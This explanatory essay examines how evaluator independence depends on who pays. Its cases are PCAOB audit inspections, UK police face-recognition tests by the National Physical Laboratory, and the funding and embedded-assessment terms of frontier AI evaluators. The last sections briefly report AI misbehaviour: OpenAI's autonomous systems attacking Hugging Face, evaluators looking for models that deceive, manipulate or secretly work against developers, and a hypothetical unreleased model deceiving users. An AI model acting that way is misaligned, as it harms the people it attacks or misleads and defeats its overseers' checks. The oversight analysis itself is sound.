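There is fairly good evidence that inspection works while the client still pays. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, based on whether their countries allowed inspections by the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may have weaker auditors anyway, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. But the result agrees with the evidence on back-checks at Gujarat factories that still hired their own auditors.

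Inspection has to be frequent or well aimed to deter anyone. Suppose inspectors examine one audit in ten and notice shading half the time. In the earlier example, this raises the chance of detection from 10% to 14.5% and the expected loss to $1.45 million, still less than the $1.8 million gain. Adding the ban on consulting cuts the gain to $0.9 million, well below the expected loss, so the auditor does better by being honest.

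The PCAOB's latest inspection results have raised doubts about the PCAOB itself. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence, using figures from *Big four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The first four firms listed, the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of US stock market value.

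| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 20% to 8% in a year, when the earlier trend pointed to 14% or 17%. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is skeptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Audit firms can contest a draft report in private, first before the PCAOB's board and then by asking the SEC, which oversees the board, to review it. The four firms' reports carried dates spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, and Kramer suspects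 that the board or the SEC removed some findings.

Kramer admits that this is speculation, and some evidence points the other way. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), so a low figure is less unusual than it seems next to the worse years that followed. The same article reported that inspectors were already finding improvement in 2025, before the new board members took office. Inspectors have also not been lenient with everyone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), they found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

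Still, outsiders can't tell whether the auditors improved or the PCAOB's inspectors became more lenient, and recent events give them reason to ask. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*), and the SEC's chief accountant is a former EY partner. Kramer has no evidence that either intervened for EY, but asks whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

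The PCAOB's 2026 budget was 9.4% lower than the year before. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, a further 3% cut that still needs SEC approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August, the board planned to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

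These changes may turn out well. The new strategy is meant to spot poor audits faster, and the SEC's chief accountant has acknowledged that inspections focused on quality controls might be harder on firms, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*. But the SEC, unlike audit clients, can cut the PCAOB's budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body to oversee AI auditors, with power to revoke their accreditation. That body would need protection from whoever controls its budget and appointments, especially if that were a government eager to use the systems under review.

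### Liability

Lawsuits and prosecutions raise L, the loss an evaluator suffers after someone exposes a bad report. But even a huge penalty does little to deter people who don't expect it. Andersen lost everything, and that prospect should have outweighed even $100 million a year, but the partners evidently thought the risk was small or manageable.

The penalty was also poorly targeted. The conviction concerned the destruction of documents, not the quality of the audits. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, Andersen's collapse put 28,000 people out of work, most of whom had presumably never worked on Enron's accounts. In the French case against TÜV Rheinland, the penalty was better targeted but came many years late. An AI evaluator's victims may find it even harder to win damages, because a claimant who loses a benefit would have to learn that an AI system was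 responsible, obtain the evaluation, and prove that a competent evaluator would have caught the fault.

### Disclosure

Disclosing a tie to the client is easy and lets readers discount the report, but they may not discount it enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants guessed the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid for high guesses gave more biased advice when the guessers knew about the incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but by too little, so disclosure left them worse off.

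For example, suppose an adviser would normally exaggerate by $2. After disclosing the conflict, the adviser exaggerates by $5, either to make up for the expected discount or because the listener has had fair warning. If the listener then subtracts $1, the listener's guess is $4 too high instead of $2.

Later work suggests that disclosure can help in a different way, by leading advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, so that they had nothing to declare. Disclosure may therefore work better on evaluators who can afford to refuse a client than on those who can't. Professional standards and repeat customers, both absent from a coin-guessing game, could also make an adviser more careful.

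Knowing about a financial tie doesn't ensure that people take it seriously, either. Enron's directors knew roughly what the company paid Andersen, and several told Senate investigators that the size of the fees didn't matter much.

### The levers these rules leave alone

| Safeguard | Sponsor's lever that it weakens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on other services | Renewal | The evaluation fee can still be large |
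| Partner rotation | Renewal, for one partner | The firm keeps the client |
| Firm rotation | Renewal | The client picks the next firm |
| Cooling-off period | Later jobs | It covers few jobs for a short time |
| Public inspection | None directly, but giving in becomes riskier | The inspector may be weak or lenient |
| Liability | None directly, but giving in becomes riskier | Penalties come late and often miss the people responsible |
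| Disclosure | None directly, but may deter some conflicts | Readers discount too little |

None of these safeguards lets the evaluator decide the scope of the work, what access it gets to the system or whether the result is published. Company auditors need less help with these three things because other rules cover them. Accounting and auditing standards define what an audit must examine. An auditor who can't get the records can refuse to approve the accounts, and listed companies have to publish their accounts with the auditor's opinion.

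Independence doesn't help with controls that auditors aren't asked to examine, and even in company audits, a government can change what they examine. An SEC proposal in 2026 would let large companies wait five years after going public before an auditor has to check their financial controls. An accountant quoted in Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* says the largest companies now need that check by their second annual filing, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could benefit from the change.

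AI evaluation has few equivalents of these background rules. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes. Every system gave auditors some access to confidential information, and nearly all had specific standards defining the audit. AI auditors often had neither. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that when developers do share private information, they can strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

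The Robodebt review shows that the independence rules can do little alone. A ban on other services might have stopped PwC from hoping for the next phase of work, but it would not have widened the scope of PwC's work or made the department publish the report. An inspector might have found that PwC had done everything its contract required.

### When there are few clients or few evaluators

The rules for company audits assume that a firm has many clients and that a client can choose among several firms. Large companies, however, may have little choice. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that large multinationals can use only the biggest audit firms, and that an audit committee chair complained the independence rules left the company with no choice. If one of the Big Four runs a company's internal audit and another designs its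 financial software, only the other two can audit it. The number of firms registered with the PCAOB fell by about 21% between 2021 and 2025, according to a Bloomberg Law opinion article, *US Audit Board Proposal Would Preserve Quality and Ease Burdens* (2026). The SEC is reviewing its independence rules, though its chief accountant denies any plan to weaken them.

Suppose one defense ministry buys nearly all the evaluations of military AI in a country. Rotation would move an evaluator from one of the ministry's projects to another, so the ministry would still control the evaluator's future income. A ban on other services could make the evaluator even more dependent, because it would lose the outside work that lets it survive a dispute with the ministry. The limits on the American research centers' outside work have the same drawback.

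A shortage of evaluators weakens these safeguards in other ways. If only three firms can test a system for a rare danger, rotation soon brings back the first one. The firms will also review one another's work, which could lead them to go easy on each other. Long cooling-off periods could leave too few people qualified to do the tests. A regulator would hesitate to revoke the accreditation of one firm in three, so the most serious penalty would deter much less. Disclosure won't help a reader find an evaluator without ties if none exists.

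Inspectors would also have fewer reports to examine. The PCAOB examined 64 of EY's audits in each of the last two years, enough to show that a fall in the share of deficient audits from 28% to 5% was very unlikely to be luck. An AI evaluator might produce six reports in a year. If 28% of its work was deficient, inspectors who examined all six reports would still have about a 14% chance of finding no deficient ones. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the evaluator was good. Inspectors would do better to repeat some of the tests themselves, provided they had the same access to the system as the evaluator.

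## What happens when a government agency pays for tests of its own AI?

Accounting rules specify what a company's auditor must examine and require the company to publish the result. A government agency that pays for a test of its own AI system often decides for itself what to test and whether to publish. British police use of face recognition is a good case for studying the effects, because academics studied it without police funding and a national laboratory tested it with police and ministry funding.

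The police use the technology in two main ways. In live face recognition, software compares the faces of people passing cameras in a public place with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and alerts officers to possible matches. In retrospective face recognition, officers use a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera, to search for a similar face among photographs of people the police have detained.

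### Eight correct matches

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Two academics watched the last six from the control rooms, attended briefings and planning meetings, and described what they saw in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). A human rights project backed by the Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder, funded their work. They needed the police for access and documents, but not for income. They sent the force a draft so that it could correct errors and reply, and it chose not to reply.

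The software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyze. Officers in the control room dismissed 16 of them as not credible and tried to stop someone in the other 26 cases, but four people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22 and found that the software had identified 8 correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were correct matches, but Fussey and Murray warn that this figure counts only verified matches. If the four people who got away were all on the watchlist, the share would rise to 29%. The match was correct in 36% of the 22 completed stops, but with so few stops, the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%.

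Accuracy was a small part of their report. They thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, because no law explicitly authorized them and the police had not properly shown the need for them. Some watchlist entries were out of date, so the software flagged people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers also tended to presume they should act on an alert. During the trials in Stratford, the police spoke of reassuring the community and pointed to an assessment of the trials' local impact, which planners had compiled from police statistics and intelligence without asking residents.

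### The police's own test

In August 2021 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, awarded London's Metropolitan Police money to test the accuracy and fairness of face recognition. The contract went to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, which tested the software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the results.

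NPL recruited people, mostly through agencies for actors and extras, and sent them into the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. It then replayed the video against test watchlists, supplemented with about 178,000 other police photographs. Because NPL knew the recruits' identities, it could tell when the software had missed one of them, unlike the observers of the earlier trials.

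Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match only if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police want, but it also produces more false matches. At the default threshold of 0.6, with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the system recognized 89% of the listed participants who walked past and wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 people who were not on the list. With a watchlist of 1,000, the false match rate fell to 1 in 60,000. Earlier versions of the software had recognized about 72% and wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,000.

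The threshold also affected fairness. The software made no false matches at 0.64 but falsely matched seven participants at 0.6. Below 0.6, false matches increased and disproportionately affected Black people. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible, and judged the system "equitable" between ethnic groups at those settings.

That judgment depended partly on a rule that a difference between groups counts only if it is statistically significant. The rule is conventional, and NPL adopted it before seeing the results, but seven falsely matched people are too few to reveal a moderate bias. Black participants made up about 28% of the group, so if the system were unbiased, about two of the seven would be Black. If four had been Black, chance alone would produce an imbalance that large about 10% of the time, and NPL would not have counted it as significant. "No significant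 bias" can therefore mean either that the software is fair or that the test found too few errors to tell.

### How both sets of numbers can be right

| | Essex academics (2019) | NPL (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | A research project with public research funding | The Home Office, through the Metropolitan Police |
| Main question | Were the trials lawful and well run? | Is the software accurate and fair? |
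| Correct matches | 8 of 42 alerts | 89% of participants on the watchlist |
| False matches | 14 of 22 completed stops | About 1 in 6,000 passers-by |
| Officers' decisions | Included | Left out |

The figures differ mostly because they count different things. If 60,000 people walk past the cameras on a busy day and five of them are on a watchlist of 10,000, the software would produce about ten false alerts and four or five correct ones at the rates NPL measured. It would falsely flag only about 1 in 6,000 people, but about 70% of its alerts would be false because almost nobody in the crowd is on the list.

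The 2019 results are consistent with this arithmetic. If all 34 unconfirmed alerts were false and the software of the time wrongly flagged 1 person in 1,000, the cameras would have scanned about 34,000 people over six deployments. That is plausible for cameras that normally scan many thousands of faces an hour. Campaigners and evaluators were already arguing about the same choice of denominator in 2019. Fussey and Murray noted a widely repeated claim that 98% of British police matches were false. Other evaluators replied that false matches should be measured as a share of all faces scanned, which gives a far lower figure.

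Someone deciding whether to walk through a square needs the rate per passer-by, while an officer about to stop somebody needs the rate per alert. A legislature needs both rates and the number of wanted people the cameras find.

NPL's way of counting makes the technology look better, but this is weak evidence of capture. The laboratory followed international standards for biometric testing, and an evaluator with a different payer might well have done the same. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the report's scope. The police asked about the software, so the report does not examine whether they had legal authority to use it or how officers behaved after an alert. The academics' funding probably shaped their questions too, since a human rights project was likely to look for human rights problems.

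### Who decides what a test result means

NPL could recommend a threshold, but the police chose which one to use. Mansfield told a parliamentary committee he believed the police had not used the settings that showed bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. He may have been right, but the MPs needed to know which settings the police had used, and a laboratory test could not establish that.

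The police also summarized the findings for the public on the web page *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reporting that at some settings the live system showed no statistically significant difference between groups. This was true, but it shifted the emphasis from NPL's advice about low thresholds to the existence of safe ones.

Another force, Essex Police, applied the advice to the wrong product. It said it would set its live system at 0.6 or above to treat groups fairly. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out the mistake: the number came from NPL's test of software by NEC, while Essex used software by Corsight. A similarity score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in both products, just as 30 degrees is a different temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.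 Essex Police now publishes an NPL evaluation of the Corsight software.

Essex Police later paused live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, before auditors from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, arrived. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes the pause and says that its audits of two forces found both good practice and room for improvement. So a police force that pays for a test does not always want reassurance, although it may have been easier for Essex to stop using a new tool than for 43 forces to give up a familiar one.

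### Bias in the national search tool

The familiar tool was the face search in the Police National Database, which forces across the United Kingdom use to share intelligence. Officers run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office buys the software, made by Cognitec, and supplies the system to the police, so when it commissioned NPL's test it was paying for a test of its own system. A Home Office minister explained in a written answer to Parliament, Jones's *Police* (2025), that the ministry had commissioned the test as the system's provider, so that forces could check that they were meeting their legal duty on equality.

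It already had some reason for concern. The Home Office upgraded the software in 2021, and its own tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches. The tests also found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

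The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 people from its earlier study and a test database of about 180,000 images. The software ranked the right photograph first in all but three of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. NPL then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was a mistake. The table gives the share of those searches that returned a false match at a threshold of 0.8.

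| Person in the search photograph | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% |

Wilding and Boffey reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at certain settings. The exact ratio is uncertain because the rate for white women is probably based on a single false match in about 800 searches. The high rate for Black women is much more certain because it is based on nearly 60 false matches in about 590 searches.

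False matches were probably more common in real use than in the test at the same threshold, because the national database is about 100 times as large as NPL's and so contains more lookalikes. A false match can put someone whose photograph the police already hold on a list of possible suspects for a crime someone else committed.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in NPL's test, but it found only 91.9% of the people it should have, down from nearly all at a lower threshold. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, a gap that had barely existed at the lower threshold.

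The database was also running an old version of the software, 5.5, when Cognitec was selling version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. Cognitec has an obvious interest in saying so, and NPL was right to test the version the police were using.

### A higher threshold for a month

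Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey obtained council documents showing that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to one document, the change reduced bias by race, age and sex, but the results were "of limited benefit" to a tactic that had once worked.

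At 25,000 searches a month, this means the number returning a possible match fell from about 14,000 to 3,500. The forces had a reasonable complaint if many of the lost matches were correct, because an unidentified attacker may hurt someone else. But the percentages count every possible match, whether or not it was correct.

NPL's results give a rough check on the complaint. At a threshold of 0.9, the software still found about 92% of the people it should have found. If real searches behaved like the test, most of the matches lost in the three-quarters drop would have been false leads. But real searches are probably harder. NPL's photographs were generally sharp and well lit, while a security camera image may be blurred or show half a face, which lowers the right person's score. To settle the question, the police would have needed to check how many of a sample of the lost matches were correct,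 and the figures that forces used to win the argument don't include that.

The Home Office's main defense is that officers check every result. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews the match, and neither may treat the match alone as evidence. Officers also have more time for these checks in a retrospective search than after a live alert. But NPL reports that it tested only the algorithm and that correction of bias by operators was outside its scope, so the ministry was relying on the part of the system that its evaluator had not examined. The London trials give some reason for caution about officers' checks, because officers there judged all 14 of the wrong matches credible enough to stop someone.

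By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match. Someone whom detectives visit and then rule out may never learn that face recognition led to the visit.

### When officials knew and when the public did

Hanson's *Biometrics* (2025), another minister's written answer, gives most of the official timeline, and the council documents fill in the rest.

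| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The Home Office agrees the testing contracts, and NPL begins to share early findings |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias, and their council then orders a higher threshold |
| The month after the order | The council reverses it |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | NPL delivers its final report |
| October 2025 | NPL updates the report for publication |
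| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

The public therefore waited about 15 months longer than the police chiefs. At the current rate, forces would have run roughly 350,000 face searches between the reversal and publication.

Early findings can be wrong, and NPL did not finish its report until April 2025, which explains some of this delay. But the police had found the early results solid enough to change the threshold nationwide, and the last eight months of the delay are harder to explain by scientific caution. On the day it published the report, the Home Office also released a favorable test of a replacement algorithm and opened a consultation on a new law, so the public heard about the fault and the remedy at the same time.

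The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) made the findings sound milder than they were. It said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. It also said that the police had reissued training and guidance, but it didn't mention that the threshold had been raised and that the increase was then reversed.

The Home Office and the police council refused to tell journalists which threshold the police were using. But according to the Home Office's own summary, the software at the police's setting would find a person who was in the database in over 99% of searches. NPL measured 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9, where it found no false matches, so the police must have been using a lower threshold.

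The regulator heard nothing for more than a year, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police about their use of data. The ICO's deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Hanson answered that the Home Office briefed the regulator before publication, which is true, but the briefing came only about a week before. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), four local officials who oversee police forces, wrote in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that the absence of known harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design."

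### An honest report with little effect

NPL appears to have stayed independent of the Home Office, its sponsor. It told the ministry that its system was biased, gave figures for each group, and identified a threshold at which the false matches disappeared. Nothing in the published record suggests that the Home Office asked it to soften the report, and the laboratory does not seem to have suffered for its candor. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) explains that NPL also tested the replacement algorithm, made by Idemia, for the ministry. The contracts for the two tests may have overlapped, so this is only modest evidence that the ministry was willing to rehire NPL after its criticism.

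The earlier renewal inequality implies that an evaluator loses little by reporting honestly if the client will renew anyway. NPL seems to have been in roughly that position, which probably helped keep its report honest. But it did not make the client act on the report or publish it. For more than a year after NPL's warning, people whose photographs were in the database faced much the same risk of a false match as if NPL had found nothing.

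The Home Office commissioned the test, and the police council first responded much as a safety advocate would have wanted. Individual forces then pushed back because they had crimes to solve and noticed at once that they were losing leads. With several bodies involved, the finding could be buried without anyone intending it. The people who stood to gain from the higher threshold, mostly women, young people and members of ethnic minorities with photographs on file, could not object to the reversal because they didn't know about it.

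This was a milder failure than the Robodebt review, which PwC never delivered. The Home Office eventually published NPL's full report, including its most embarrassing numbers, and bought a replacement algorithm. Without Home Office money, the test might not have happened, since few outsiders could have obtained the software and 180,000 custody photographs. An agency that feared losing control of its results might commission fewer tests.

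The replacement raises the same question about use. Ministers say NPL's test shows the new algorithm *can* operate with no statistically significant bias. The old one also produced no false matches in testing at a threshold of 0.9, though at that setting it found some groups less often than others. It matters to the public which threshold the police choose, whether they publish it, and whether anyone outside the police can object if they lower it.

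### The planned watchdog

The Home Office asked the national police inspectorate to examine how well the manual checks work, a question that NPL's test left out. The Home Office said the inspectorate would decide when and how to publish its findings. This is an improvement on the NPL contract, because the body under review does not control publication.

A permanent, independent oversight body may follow. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government said it would write specific powers and duties for police face recognition into law and create the body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The body would take over the work of several existing watchdogs. The rules would also apply to other public bodies.

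William Webster, the commissioner who currently oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked who would decide whether a particular use of the technology works and is acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. He had already argued after the NPL affair that regulators need relevant research promptly.

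A new watchdog's power to obtain information will matter as much as its independence. The ICO was independent of the Home Office in 2024, and the police did not pay it to approve the software, but it could not respond to a finding that nobody had sent it. A new watchdog would be in the same position unless the law required agencies to hand over their test results and report any later changes to the settings. The EU's AI Act gives a public authority a role before some police systems go into use, but a check then would not have caught a threshold that police forces lowered years after the system went live.

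## Who pays the evaluators of frontier AI models, and what else do they depend on?

The Home Office paid an outside laboratory to test its face search tool, but the companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable ones at any given time, do most of their testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced each evaluation in the companies' public model reports to the organization that did it and to that organization's funders. Outsiders did about 166 of the 519 evaluations it counted.

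The same outside evaluators appear in different companies' reports. Much of their money comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government funders, sometimes including the developers whose models they help evaluate. The funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders had chosen evaluators at random. These findings cover only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose.

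Evaluators that rely on the same few funders can make similar mistakes. If one foundation supports three evaluators because it favors a particular approach to testing, they may share blind spots. All three would also struggle if the foundation stopped funding them.

### Gifts, contracts and free computing

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems, has one of the stricter funding policies. It is funded mainly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units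 in which companies measure model use.

Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were all unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings, and the companies themselves gave it no money. Transluce has done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if it discloses the payment and requires the developer to do the same. The policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so these figures would not include a gift from someone who had just left.

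Donors can't take back an unrestricted gift after a harsh report, but they can decide not to give again. Suppose an evaluator had revenue of $10 million, 32% of it from Anthropic's employees, and criticizing Anthropic made those gifts 10 percentage points less likely to recur. The expected loss would be $320,000 a year, even with no contract at stake. The real effect could be much smaller, since the employees presumably decide separately and some may give because they want an outsider to check their employer. When Transluce evaluates OpenAI, the donations could even make it harsher, because far more of the money comes from a rival's staff.

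Other evaluators have closer business ties to the developers. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a list of organizations it has worked for, which includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind but may leave out work worth less than $30,000. As a client, OpenAI helped fund the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. In 2026, Epoch AI used the test to evaluate a system from Google DeepMind, OpenAI's competitor. OpenAI's funding doesn't make the scores wrong, but readers need to know about it.

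Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers' intentions, offers a monitoring product called Watcher. It also did several joint research projects with OpenAI before becoming one of the company's assessors. These projects give Apollo knowledge of OpenAI's methods that a newcomer would lack, but they may also make it harder for Apollo to criticize methods it has helped to study.

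Government institutes don't need the companies' money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. But the institutes do need the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary, so the institutes have less control over their access than over their budgets.

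Governments have their own interests in the results. The network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes now presents outside evaluation in its guidance as crucial to "trusted adoption" of AI. It is reasonable to want people to adopt systems that work, but a government that has promised growth from AI may not welcome a report that delays it. A government can also influence evaluators outside its own institute. For example, METR could lose a donor if Britain cut the AI Security Institute's budget.

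### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, often shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing at that stage was too late. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo said the problem behind the attack arose much earlier in development than any final test. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, which an outsider can't learn by questioning the model. Apollo therefore wanted embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal systems.

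Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access," after Anthropic announced a similar plan. Ten days later, OpenAI published the areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

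Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior. OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. The table compares these terms with the ways a paying sponsor can usually influence an evaluator.

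| Lever | What OpenAI controls | What Transluce gets |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | It invites the organization and must approve each person | The stated reasons for screening are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Scope | It selects the internal tests that Transluce may review | Transluce can add some tests of its own |
| Access | It decides whether to grant requests for more | Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
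| Publication | It can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI | Transluce controls the rest of the report and can disclose that restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Renewal | It can decline to continue | Both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details |

OpenAI has kept some control over every lever in the table without paying Transluce a fee. Its protocols also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods," which presumably address the sixth lever, later jobs.

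The ban on publishing results about internal models may prove the most important restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI has not released. If that model deceives its users and the released ones don't, the public report will leave out the deception. OpenAI has a fair reason for secrecy, since a description of an unreleased model could help competitors. But companies use such models for their own work, so a fault in one can cause harm before the model reaches any customer.

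However, OpenAI's managers can't keep the full findings from everyone, because Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the committee. The deputy secretary in the Robodebt affair faced no such arrangement with PwC. But the committee belongs to the organization under review, and outsiders can't tell whether it acts on what it reads.

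Apollo has a longer assignment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

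Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but if an engineer tells Apollo about a skipped safety check that left no written trace, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI confirms it.

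METR's assignment is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will set its own priorities within the access the two sides agree on.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's staff, though they will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like" contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. OpenAI may get very good advice from Goodfire, but someone who wants an independent assessment of OpenAI should give more weight to the other three.

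### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR had just finished a similar assessment at Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access," and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to maintain when evaluators work in the company's offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied the six with equipment and workspace and could require them to redact sensitive findings.

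METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

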